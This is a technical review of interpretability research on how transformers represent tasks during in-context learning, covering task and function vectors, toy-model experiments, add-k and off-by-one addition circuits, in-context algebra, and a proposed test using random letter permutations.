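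They started with only three tasks of each kind. After a long sequence from task $k$, the average hidden state, minus the average over all tasks, is the task vector $\theta_k$. Earlier in a sequence, they approximated the state as

$$h_t \approx \mu_t + \sum_k \beta_{t,k}\, \theta_k + \nu_{s_t},$$

where $\mu_t$ is the overall average at that position, $\nu_{s_t}$ depends on the current token, and the weights $\beta_{t,k}$ are at least zero and add up to 1. With three tasks, the weights place the state somewhere in a triangle whose corners are the task vectors.

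The weights closely followed the probability of each task given the sequence so far. For example, if three dice are equally likely at first and show a six with probability 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, then after two sixes the probabilities of the dice are in the ratio 0.01 : 0.09 : 0.36, or about 2%, 20% and 78%. The state should then contain roughly $0.02\,\theta_1 + 0.20\,\theta_2 + 0.78\,\theta_3$. The approximation fitted well in most layers, but in the last two layers of the Markov model it explained only 60% and 52% of the variation.

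This could be a by-product that the model doesn't use, so Yan and colleagues replaced the state's position in the triangle with a random one and checked whether the output changed to match. The divergence between the model's prediction and that of the chosen mixture fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. Positions calculated with the corners swapped or rotated did not work, which means each corner stands for a particular task.

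If the vectors in language models work in the same way, an ambiguous prompt produces a mixture of the vectors for the candidate tasks, and more demonstrations move that mixture towards the vector for one task. The extra demonstrations would then change the vector without adding any input-output pairs to it.

### Many rare tasks

Yan and colleagues then used more uneven training data, in which three common tasks supplied 90% of the sequences and between one and 1,024 rare tasks shared the other 10%. With few rare tasks, the models' predictions resembled those of a system that recognises which stored task it has been given. With many rare tasks, the models shifted towards learning from the context, and this shift happened earlier in training as the number of rare tasks increased.

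Adding rare tasks also left less data for each one, so either change could have caused the shift. When Yan and colleagues held the data per rare task constant, the shift disappeared over the range they could test. Making the model wider or training it for longer only delayed the shift. They conclude that the amount of data per task drives the shift, not the model's capacity.

That result is probably consistent with the capacity limit near 7,000 chains. Adding chains in the earlier experiments also made each chain appear less often, which would slow memorisation and help to produce the lower threshold. The upper threshold concerns very long training on thousands of chains, far more tasks than Yan and colleagues used.

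### Where new tasks go

Three task vectors that add up to zero span only a plane, but a new die has five free probabilities. A model can't fit all possible dice onto a plane without putting some very different dice close together, so small errors in the state would change the prediction a lot. Yan and colleagues prove more generally that if the new tasks vary in many more directions than the stored task vectors span, an accurate model must represent some new tasks at a distance from the stored ones. The proof doesn't establish which direction the states must move in.

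In the trained models, the average states for new tasks moved almost at right angles to the stored tasks. Early in training, much of the average state for a new task lay in the plane of the common tasks. In models with many rare tasks, this share later fell to nearly zero. A low share is weak evidence by itself, because a random direction in 128 dimensions would on average have only 2/128, or 1.6%, of its squared length in any given plane. Yan and colleagues raise this objection themselves and answer that the separation developed during training and that the directions used for new tasks, unlike random ones, turned out to be necessary.

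To find those directions, they searched for a small subspace, at right angles to the plane, whose removal damaged predictions on the rare tasks. They then tested each subspace on the common tasks and on new ones. The table shows how much of the benefit from context the model lost. At 100%, the context no longer helps, and above 100% the model does worse than without context.

| Experiment | Common-task subspace removed: loss on common tasks | Loss on new tasks | Second subspace removed: loss on common tasks | Loss on new tasks |
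|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Linear regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

Removing random subspaces of the same size caused a drop of only 2 to 3%. Each intervention damages one ability and mostly spares the other, a pattern called a *double dissociation*. This is strong evidence that recognition and learning can be separate within a single model, and the clearest result of this kind for the two abilities as defined here.

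In the second intervention, Yan and colleagues subtracted the component multiplied by a factor greater than 1, which reverses it instead of just removing it. This could do more damage than ordinary ablation, but it can't explain why the common tasks were hardly affected.

The search also used rare tasks from the training data, while the table's last column covers tasks that weren't in it. Both kinds of task evidently depend on the same directions, so the model hasn't necessarily stored every task it was trained on. If a task is rare enough, the model may work it out from the context each time, as it does with a new task.

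The second subspace linearly encodes statistics of the context, such as how often each face of the die has come up. For dice, these statistics determine the prediction, so the hidden state can represent a new task through statistics of the demonstrations. For Markov chains, the statistics might cover only the transitions out of the current state, as in the induction circuit, rather than the whole transition table. Showing that these directions are also enough to control the predictions would require copying this component from a sequence of rolls of one new die into a sequence from another, and checking whether the predictions change to match the first die.

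### The same measurements in pretrained models

Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The familiar tasks were 12 of Todd and colleagues' word tasks, such as antonyms and translation into French, and the unfamiliar tasks were variants of these with an unnatural change to the input word or the answer. As they added demonstrations of a familiar task, the hidden state moved towards that task's vector. For the unfamiliar variants, it stayed nearly at right angles to the vectors of the familiar tasks. Gemma-3-4B was the only exception.

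These observations, made without interventions, are much weaker evidence than the experiments on dice. In a space of thousands of dimensions, almost any state unrelated to a few chosen tasks will be nearly at right angles to those tasks' directions. A familiar task left out of the chosen group would probably look the same. The result rules out the idea that the model represents the variants as mixtures of the familiar tasks, but it doesn't show that the model learns them from the demonstrations, or that recognition and learning depend on different directions.

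A second observation concerns only recognition. Bigelow and colleagues had studied how a model's belief about which persona to adopt changes as the prompt includes more statements by that persona. Yan and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 such statements and expressed its hidden state as a mixture of the vectors for three personas. The weight of the correct persona rose from one third to 0.95. This resembles the dice results, except that there is no known correct probability to compare the weight with.

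### When no fixed vector forms

Training a model on a known set of tasks doesn't always produce a task vector. Yan and colleagues trained another model on strings of 20 balanced brackets (a shorter example is "(()())") scattered among random digits. Each task was one particular string, and the model had to predict the brackets as they appeared. If the model's state settled into a task vector, the string's identity and the last few brackets should explain nearly all of the state's variation. They explained almost none of it where a bracket had to match one far back in the string.

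The number of brackets still open left 58 to 84% of the variation unexplained, whereas the full sequence of brackets so far left only about 3%, so the model kept the whole history instead of summarising it. Long dependence alone doesn't stop the vectors from forming, because they still formed for chains in which the next state depended on the previous ten. They seem not to form when no fixed number of recent tokens is enough to predict the next one.

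In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang and colleagues found that vectors can also fail to form in much simpler cases. They trained small transformers on input-output pairs and patched hidden states into prompts without demonstrations, as Hendel and colleagues had done. When every pair had a separator between the input and the output, like the arrow in "hot → cold", they found no sign of a task vector. Vectors appeared only when the pairs had no separator and the prompt began with an extra token, where they could later insert the vector.

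They suggest that pretrained models attach a meaning to the arrow and summarise the task there, while in a model trained from scratch the arrow is only a filler at a predictable position. If so, summarising the task at the final arrow is a convention that language models pick up from text, and a task representation could easily be elsewhere in the prompt.

In linear regression, task vectors worked best in models with three to five layers. In deeper models, information about the task seemed to spread over several layers. The vector was often most distinct after about four demonstrations, just before further demonstrations stopped helping, and then became less distinct.

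A model can lack a usable task vector even when its architecture could support one, because ordinary training does not reward storing the task in a single place. Yang and colleagues trained an eight-layer model on tasks that included computing $(ax + b) \bmod 1000$, with $a$ equal to 1, 2 or 3 and $b$ equal to 0, 1 or 2. Identifying one of these nine rules takes only about 3.2 bits, yet with ordinary training, patching a hidden state into the model gave nearly random answers. They then added a term to the training loss that rewarded the model for answering correctly from the patched state alone. With this change, patching the vector into a middle or late layer worked almost as well as providing the demonstrations.

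### Vectors for regression

Regression is an important case because the tasks don't come from a fixed list. Yang and colleagues trained a three-layer model on tasks that each used a set of six weights $w$ to turn an input $x$ into the output $w^\top x$. They drew a new $w$ for every prompt, so the model couldn't have stored each task. With the task vector in place, the mean squared error was about 0.25, which was higher than with the demonstrations in the prompt but well below the error of about 1.2 for guessing.

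Recognition could still explain part of this. The weights came from six clusters, each centred on a point where one weight is 1 and the others are 0. A vector could identify the cluster, and the later layers could then use its centre. If each weight varies around the centre with a standard deviation of 0.25, which fits the reported error for guessing, this method would have an error of $6 \times 0.25^2 \approx 0.38$. An error of 0.25 is lower, so the vector probably also contains information about the individual weights. It is therefore one of the few extracted vectors that seem to carry part of a mapping that the model has worked out from demonstrations.

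Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, got less encouraging results with other extraction methods. They used 12-layer transformers trained only on regression, and gave them prompts with more demonstrations than any in training. The models hadn't learned to handle positions that far along, and their predictions got worse. A vector that encodes the task should help restore their accuracy. Function vectors helped somewhat for linear functions. *In-context vectors*, which are computed from differences between hidden states, made the predictions worse.

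A weighted sum of all the attention heads' outputs worked much better. Saglam and colleagues trained one weight per head, 96 in total, to reduce the error on long prompts, and the models then did about as well on them as on prompts of normal length. Fine-tuning about 196,000 parameters by a standard method brought no notable improvement, so they concluded that the benefit comes from encoding the task.

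That conclusion goes a little too far. The demonstrations stayed in the prompt, so the vector didn't have to encode the function. It could have corrected whatever goes wrong at unfamiliar positions and let the model use the demonstrations as usual. The measurements of the last hidden state are compatible with this explanation. For linear functions, its divergence from the state at normal prompt lengths fell from 1.10 to 0.30 with the learned vector. Adding the vector for one function to a prompt that demonstrates another would be a better test, because the answer should change to fit the vector's function only if the vector encodes that function.

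### How far toy results carry over

The small models are most useful as counterexamples. One trained transformer is enough to show that a task vector can carry a new table, that a model can learn a new task without a task vector, or that a stored task can fail to produce one. These conclusions hold whether or not language models are similar, but the toy experiments provide little evidence of how often each case occurs in language models.

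The thresholds don't carry over to language models. Ninety-four is specific to ten-state chains, a two-layer model and a particular training procedure, and Gibson and colleagues moved it by a factor of ten with a single change. It is also unclear what to count as a separate task in ordinary text, because antonyms, plurals and translation aren't random draws from one distribution, and they share words, formats and intermediate steps. Yan and colleagues used a more realistic mixture of common and rare tasks, and their results suggest that one language model could store the common tasks and work out the rare ones from the prompt.

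Some trends in small models even run opposite to those in language models. Vectors became harder to find in regression models with more than a few layers, yet Hendel and colleagues easily extracted them from language models with dozens. They took these vectors from the arrow token, which had prevented vectors from forming in small models. New tasks in the toy experiments also come from the same distribution as the training tasks, so the models have had much practice with that kind of problem. A language model may never have had comparable practice with arbitrary permutations of the alphabet.

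Gibson and colleagues suggest that larger models work in broadly the same way, processing parts of the context in early layers, combining them into a vector, and applying that vector in later layers. This fits the two stages that Bakalova and colleagues had found in Gemma-2 2B.

In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) directly tested a prediction from regression theory in a language model. For regression tasks whose weights vary in only $r$ directions out of $d$, they show that the main part of the estimation error depends on $r$, not $d$. They infer that a model that exploits this should keep its task information in a small subspace. In Llama-3-8B, they copied a subspace of about 70 dimensions, out of 4,096, from prompts with consistent demonstrations into corrupted ones. This restored 78.8% of the lost accuracy, while copying all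 the other dimensions restored none.

So the task information was indeed concentrated in a few directions. But the theory is about estimating new weights from demonstrations, and the prompts used factual relations that the model had already seen in training. A small subspace would also be enough to select one of those relations, so the test can't show that the model estimates new weights.

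## Unfamiliar tasks in pretrained language models

A task can be unfamiliar to a pretrained language model in at least four ways, and these differ greatly in how much information the demonstrations must supply.

| Kind of unfamiliarity | Example | What the demonstrations must supply |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs to a known task | The opposite of a word that no demonstration contains | Which task it is |
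| New setting of a known operation | "5 → 22, 31 → 48": add 17 | One number, or about 4.9 bits for a choice from 1 to 30 |
| New combination of known operations | "1+1=3, 2+2=5": add, then add one more | Which operations to combine, and how |
| Arbitrary mapping | "a → q, b → f": a random permutation of the alphabet | Every pair, or about 88 bits for all 26 letters |

A vector that selects stored operations and sets one or two numbers could handle every kind of task in the table except the arbitrary mapping. Most experiments on task vectors and function vectors belong near the top of the table. Hendel and colleagues and Todd and colleagues mainly tested known tasks on new query words. Zheng and colleagues' string-length rule is a new setting, because the model has to find one boundary. The two-way translation tasks combine known operations, as do the list tasks for which Todd and colleagues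 composed vectors by addition and the unnatural word tasks that Yan and colleagues found to lie outside the task subspace. Fang and colleagues' word codes are arbitrary mappings.

### New sentences for a known task

New inputs alone can make a vector fail. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested GPT-J and the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 on sentences from a corpus of reviews. One task was to find the negating word, such as "not" in "I do not call customer service often". The other was to find its scope, the part of the sentence it negates, here "call customer service often". The test sentences were new in that they combined words differently from the demonstrations, but Yanaka and Yamamoto acknowledge that the models may have read these reviews in pretraining.

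They asked for the scope in several formats and compared the models with simple heuristic baselines. The table shows accuracy with ten demonstrations.

| Task | GPT-J | Qwen3-4B | Heuristic baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 64.5% | 65.1% | |
| Negating word | 62.0% | 64.3% | 64.7% |
| Scope, copied out | 56.9% | 76.0% | 55.7% |
| Scope, in brackets within the sentence | 22.6% | 69.8% | 55.7% |
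| Scope, last word only | 24.5% | 32.6% | 56.9% |

They then tested function vectors and task vectors on the sentences that each model had answered correctly with demonstrations. For the negating word, the best vectors reached about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3. For scope, they reached only 0 to 50%.

Unfamiliarity can't explain this gap, because both tasks used the same sentences. The length of the answer probably explains some of it, though the vectors also had little effect on GPT-J when it had to output only the last word. GPT-J may be unable to do the task, since it hardly beat the baseline in any format. But Qwen3 beat the baseline by 20 points when it copied out the scope, and its vectors still did worse on scope than on the negating word. A vector that fails on a less familiar task may therefore have failed for some other reason.

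### A number that only the demonstrations reveal

Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, studied a new setting of a known operation, addition. Their task, add-$k$, is to add a fixed number $k$ to the input. Given "5 → 22, 31 → 48, 12 →", the model should answer 29. The inputs ranged from 1 to 100 and $k$ from 1 to 30. The query contains no information about $k$, whereas in many of Todd and colleagues' tasks the query itself indicates the task. For example, "iPhone 5" already suggests the answer "Apple".

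Llama-3-8B-instruct solved 87% of these problems with five demonstrations. To find the attention heads responsible, Hu and colleagues took each head's average output $\bar h_k$ over 100 prompts for each $k$ and gave every head a coefficient $c_h$ between 0 and 1. They then trained the coefficients to make

$$v_k = \sum_h c_h\, \bar h_k$$

produce correct answers when added to a zero-shot prompt, with a penalty that pushed most coefficients towards zero. The coefficients are the same for every $k$, so this training can't put the value of $k$ into the vector. That information has to come from the heads' outputs on the demonstrations. Hu and colleagues trained the coefficients on 25 values of $k$. On the other five, the vectors reached 87%, compared with 92% for demonstrations in the prompt.

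Only 33 of the 1,024 heads received coefficients above 0.2, and simply adding up their outputs gave 85%. The 33 heads that scored highest under Todd and colleagues' method gave 31%. Selecting heads by their individual effects can evidently miss a much better combination, so a function vector may score low only because the method chose the wrong heads.

Hu and colleagues then replaced the outputs of most of the 33 heads with averages over all values of $k$, which removes information about the particular $k$. With only three heads left intact, in layers 13 and 15 of 32, accuracy was 79%. With two of them it was 61%. The strongest head alone gave 21%, but multiplying its output by six raised accuracy to 85%, so its signal was accurate but weak.

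The model also relies heavily on the same three heads when the demonstrations are in the prompt. Replacing their outputs with averages over all $k$ lowered few-shot accuracy from 87% to 43%, while doing the same to random sets of three other important heads had almost no effect. Since the model still solves nearly half the problems without these heads' information about $k$, other parts of the model must also carry some of that information.

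The results were less clear in other models. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 91% with demonstrations but only 61% with the best weighted combination of heads and 29% with its top three heads. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B scored 64% with five demonstrations and 95% with an added vector, which was one head's output multiplied by five. Such a vector is averaged over 100 prompts containing 500 demonstrations in total, so it can be much less noisy than anything the model computes from a single prompt.

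### How the vector represents the number

Each of the three heads in Llama-3-8B-instruct outputs a vector of 128 numbers, but six directions account for 97% of the variation between values of $k$. Keeping only those six directions lowered the accuracy of the three-head vector from 79% to 76%.

Within the six dimensions, Hu and colleagues found directions along which the signal rises and falls periodically as $k$ increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. A pair of such signals can work like a clock hand, with a position given by

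$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{T}\right).$$

With $T = 10$, the hand points in the same direction for 7, 17 and 27, so it shows only the last digit. With $T = 50$, it points to about 50 degrees for 7 and 122 degrees for 17, so the two numbers can be distinguished. The short periods therefore encode the last digit of $k$, and the long periods encode its rough size.

Interventions support this interpretation. When Hu and colleagues kept only the four directions with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the strongest head, the model usually got the last digit right even when the answer was wrong. Removing those four directions caused many errors in the last digit.

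Hu and colleagues also traced how the heads obtain $k$ by measuring what each earlier token adds to the six-dimensional code. The output numbers in the demonstrations contributed the most. In a prompt whose demonstrations disagreed about $k$, each output contributed a signal for the difference within its own pair. For example, "5 → 22" would contribute a signal for 17, and "31 → 35" a signal for 4.

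The separate signals show that Llama uses the pairing of inputs and outputs to find $k$, though a model could find it without the pairing. If every output is 17 more than its input, the average output is also 17 more than the average input, regardless of which output belongs to which input. Add-$k$ could therefore count as pure recognition by Pan and colleagues' definition.

The signals also seem to influence one another. Across 100 prompts with the same $k$, a stronger signal from one demonstration tended to go with weaker signals from others. In the strongest head, the ten pairwise correlations among the five signals added up to about −1.7 on average, where the lowest possible sum is −2.5. The total signal therefore varied much less than it would if the five were independent. Hu and colleagues call this self-correction and suggest that later demonstrations compensate for errors in earlier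 ones. Correlations don't show which signal affects which, but changing one demonstration's signal and measuring the later ones would test this directly.

### An index, a parameter or both

Even if the vector varies with $k$, the model might store thirty separate routines, "add 1" to "add 30", and use the vector as an index to choose one. Or it might store one routine for addition and use $k$ as a parameter, so that the later layers compute $x + k$.

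The structure of the code suggests that the model represents $k$ as a numerical parameter rather than as one of thirty unrelated labels. Such labels could vary in as many as 29 directions, but the code uses about six, with separate parts for the last digit and the rough size. It also resembles how models represent numbers in addition. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that a helix, which combines periodic signals like the one for the last digit, describes the outputs of GPT-J's attention heads well when the model adds two numbers. If Llama represents numbers similarly, its later layers could process $k$ like a number written in the prompt.

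But an index can have an orderly structure too. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) describes models trained on add-$k$ tasks with a fixed list of offsets. With 4, 8 or 16 offsets, the task vectors lay along a line, and with 32 they formed a small helix with odd and even offsets on separate arcs. With so few offsets, these models could have learned a separate routine for each one and still arranged the task vectors in order.

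A stronger test would be to calculate a vector for a value of $k$ from the fitted curves, without any prompt that demonstrates that value. If the model then added that number correctly, the vector would be working as a parameter. Hu and colleagues left five values of $k$ out when training the coefficients, but this doesn't provide the stronger test because the vectors for those values still came from demonstrations of them.

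The vector probably combines an index with a parameter. Thirty of the 33 heads could contribute the same average output for every $k$. Hu and colleagues suspect that this shared output mainly ensures that the answer is a number, but it may also select addition. The other three heads specify how much to add. On this reading, the vector carries nearly five bits of information that the model computed from the demonstrations, while the ability to add comes from the weights.

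Add-$k$ illustrates the theory by Tang and colleagues better than the factual relations in their main experiment do, because the few coordinates that the model has to estimate have an obvious meaning as the digits of $k$.

### Addition with one extra step

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, tested models on off-by-one addition, which combines ordinary addition with a second step of adding one. They gave the models false sums such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", where the right continuation is 7. They assume that this task is absent or very rare in pretraining data, but did not measure its frequency.

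The experiments covered six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, using up to 32 demonstrations and numbers from 0 to 999. The correct answer never appeared as an earlier answer in the prompt, so the models couldn't copy it. All six learned to add the extra one to some extent and improved with more demonstrations. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 14B were nearly perfect with eight demonstrations.

To find the mechanism, Ye and colleagues used *path patching* on Gemma-2 9B. This is patching in which the change reaches only a chosen part of the model. They copied outputs from runs with correct sums into runs with off-by-one sums and checked whether the answer moved back from 7 to 6. This revealed three groups of heads:

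1. At each answer in the demonstrations, *previous-token heads* look back at the equals sign. The model has already begun to predict the ordinary sum there, so these heads can register that the answer is one higher than expected.
2. At the last equals sign, *function-induction heads* look back at the earlier answers and write the "+1" into the current hidden state.
3. In the last two layers, *consolidation heads* combine the signals for the ordinary and the shifted answer.

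The first two groups resemble the circuit that induction heads use to copy a token, but they transfer a change instead of a token. With 16 demonstrations and single-digit numbers, Gemma scored 86% on off-by-one addition. Replacing the outputs of six function-induction heads with their outputs from prompts with correct sums lowered accuracy to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing them with zeros or averages had the same effect. Replacing the outputs of six random heads made little difference, so the model needs the function-induction heads for the extra step.

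Ye and colleagues also added the heads' outputs to a prompt like "2=2, 3=", where the model would normally answer 3. For an input $x$, one head made $x + 1$ more likely, another made all digits above $x$ more likely, and two others made $x$ and $x - 1$ less likely. Together, nine heads favoured $x + 1$, so the "+1" comes from their combined effect and no single head encodes all of it. This test measured changes in logits rather than accuracy, so it doesn't show how often the heads would produce the right answer by themselves.

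The circuit is also incomplete. With correct sums in the prompt, Gemma's logit for the ordinary answer was on average 7.17 higher than its logit for the shifted answer. Off-by-one demonstrations changed this difference to −1.26. With only the identified circuit active, the difference was 0.56. The circuit thus reproduced 78.4% of the change, as Ye and colleagues report, but left the ordinary answer slightly ahead. Adding six more heads raised the share to 89%.

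The location of the heads suggests why standard function vectors might miss such a step. In Llama 2 7B, Todd and colleagues' ten strongest function-vector heads are all before layer 20, while the function-induction heads are in layers 29 to 31. The extra step changes a sum that the model must first compute, so it has to come late. In add-$k$, where one addition is enough, the important heads are in the middle layers.

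### Whether the extra step is new

Ye and colleagues describe the mechanism as function induction, meaning that the model infers the function $f(x) = x + 1$ from the demonstrations. But a language model is already familiar with adding one, so it could instead infer that this second step follows the first, which is also familiar.

The mechanism is flexible. When Ye and colleagues changed the offset to −2, −1 or 2, the signals of several heads changed with it. The same heads also contribute to tasks that don't involve sums. In one, the correct answer to a multiple-choice question shifts forward by one letter, so B becomes C. In another, a Caesar cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Ablating nine function-induction heads reduced Gemma's accuracy to nearly zero on the shifted questions and to zero on the cipher with a shift of two. Ablating only six left 12%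 and 36%, respectively.

However, all these extra steps are shifts, and the model handles some shifts better than others. On the Caesar cipher, Gemma did reasonably well only with shifts of −2, −1, 1, 2, 3 and 13. If it inferred the shift purely from the demonstrations, 13 should be no easier than 12. A shift of 13 is ROT13, a cipher long used online to hide spoilers, so pretraining may explain the exception. Another possible reason is that ROT13 is its own inverse, so a demonstration that turns "a" into "n" also shows that "n" becomes "a".

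Base-8 addition shows a further limit. In base 8, the digits run from 0 to 7, so some sums look the same as in ordinary arithmetic and others need a correction. Ye and colleagues gave Gemma 32 demonstrations and tested 100 prompts of each kind:

| Example in base 8 | Correction to the ordinary sum | Prompts handled correctly | Ordinary sum left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 + 16 = 76 | None | 93 | 93 |
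| 13 + 35 = 50, not 48 | Both digits | 16 | 68 |
| 25 + 16 = 43, not 41 | Last digit only | 14 | 83 |

Gemma never made a correction with the function-induction heads ablated, so the heads do contribute to this task. But the model has only learned to change the sum sometimes, without reliably learning when, so it hasn't learned base-8 addition. Task vectors also did badly on two-way mappings, which require a condition too, because the model must determine which direction applies to the current query.

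The two readings are partly compatible. The demonstrations supply the size and direction of the shift, and the weights supply addition and the ability to count up or down. Ye and colleagues haven't shown that the same mechanism could carry a function the weights don't already contain, and they explicitly limit their claim to shifts. One could test this by keeping the sum and replacing the "+1" with a random permutation of the ten digits. Specifying that permutation takes about 21.8 bits, while specifying the size of a shift takes only a few.

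High accuracy on a new task doesn't prove that the model inferred anything from the demonstrations. In a preliminary experiment, Ye and colleagues trained small transformers on equal numbers of ordinary and off-by-two sums. The models got 16.0% of ordinary sums and 10.6% of off-by-two sums right, but 75.7% of off-by-one sums, which they had never seen. They did well on off-by-one sums because they failed to distinguish the two tasks in their training data and gave answers halfway between them.

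### Symbols whose meaning changes with every prompt

For an arbitrary mapping, the model must know the operation and also use information that exists only in the prompt. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, trained small transformers from scratch on such problems. Each prompt contains facts like "pf=a", which means that combining p with f gives a. The facts come from *groups*, mathematical structures in which every row and column of the combination table contains each element exactly once. The assignment of symbols to elements is random and changes with every prompt, so the weights can't store what "p" means.

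The main model had four layers and saw up to 200 facts per prompt. With enough facts, it was nearly perfect even when neither the queried fact nor the same fact with its two inputs swapped appeared in the prompt. It also handled groups of eight elements that were not in its training data. It solved the problems in several ways:

- If the queried fact appears earlier, one attention head copies the answer. This head also copies "pf=a" when the query is "fp=", which is often but not always correct.
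- If one of the two symbols is the *identity*, which leaves other elements unchanged, the model promotes both symbols as possible answers and suppresses the identity.
- Otherwise, it can rule out answers. Suppose a group has the elements a, e, f and p, and the prompt contains "pf=a", "pp=e" and "pa=p". Since p's row must contain each element once, "pe=" can only be f.

The copying head looks up answers in the prompt, with little sign that it stores a table of them. Patching the head from prompts where copying was possible into prompts where it wasn't raised the probability of the right answer by 91 percentage points, while patching any other head raised it by at most 8. When the researchers inserted a second version of a fact with a wrong answer, the head attended to both versions and promoted both answers.

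Elimination comes closer to using a vector that carries newly learned content. The researchers found a 16-dimensional part of the final attention layer's output that represents which symbols belong to the same group, and another part that represents which answers the prompt has ruled out. When they copied the first part from one prompt into another, the model gave the answer implied by the copied group and the second prompt's ruled-out answers 99.8% of the time. The weights couldn't have stored this information, since the symbols change meaning with each prompt.

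But this is not a task vector for the whole table, because the query determines which answers are ruled out. The vector for "pe=" would be of little use for "ff=". The researchers also patched only between prompts that both contained facts, and didn't test whether a vector could replace the facts in a zero-shot prompt. Like Gibson and colleagues' induction circuit, these mechanisms show that a transformer can use a new mapping without first compressing it into one vector.

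Pretrained models seem to use lookup for small arbitrary mappings as well. Ye and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, in which the demonstrations consistently labeled business news as science, science as world news, and so on. Early layers tended towards the true topic, and late layers changed it to the false label. Some attention heads, which the experimenters called false induction heads, copied the false labels from the demonstrations. Four labels have only 24 possible orders, so the permutation contains less than five bits, but the heads could still fetch the matching false label from the prompt each time.

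### A direct test with a random permutation

None of these results shows whether a vector from a pretrained model can carry an arbitrary mapping. Hendel, Todd, Hu and Ye and their colleagues patched activations but did not use random permutations as tasks. Fang and colleagues used random codes but did not extract vectors. Combining the two approaches would give a direct test:

1. Draw a random permutation of the alphabet. The model has almost certainly never seen this one as a whole, so there is no need to guess how often a task occurs in pretraining data.
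2. Demonstrate ten of the 26 letters and hold out the other 16. Use one of the ten as a dummy query and extract the vector at the final arrow.
3. Patch the vector into zero-shot prompts for the other 25 letters, and compare the results with few-shot accuracy on the same letters.
4. Repeat this with the same ten inputs and ten outputs but different pairings, and check whether the answers follow the pairing that produced the vector.

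Few-shot accuracy would probably be high on the demonstrated letters, which an induction head can look up, but not on the held-out ones. The vector's accuracy would depend on what it contains:

| Content of the vector | Accuracy on the nine other demonstrated letters | Accuracy on the 16 held-out letters |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the output is a letter | About 4% | About 4% |
| Only the answer to the dummy query | 0% | 0% |
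| The ten outputs, without their pairing | About 10% | 0% |
| All ten pairs | Up to few-shot accuracy | About 6%, if the model rules out used letters |

The vector that Dong and colleagues' theory predicts belongs in the third row, because blending the demonstrations loses the pairing. A lookup mechanism belongs in the second row. But averaging vectors over many dummy queries would blend the looked-up answers and could make lookup resemble the third row. Distinguishing the two would therefore require results for individual vectors as well as averages.

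A low score would mean little unless the same method worked on a familiar mapping, such as "next letter", in the same format. It would also be worth trying several layers, Hu and colleagues' method of choosing heads, and vectors taken from more than one token.

If the vector stores a table of the demonstrated pairs, increasing their number from one to twenty would show how many it can hold before they interfere with one another.
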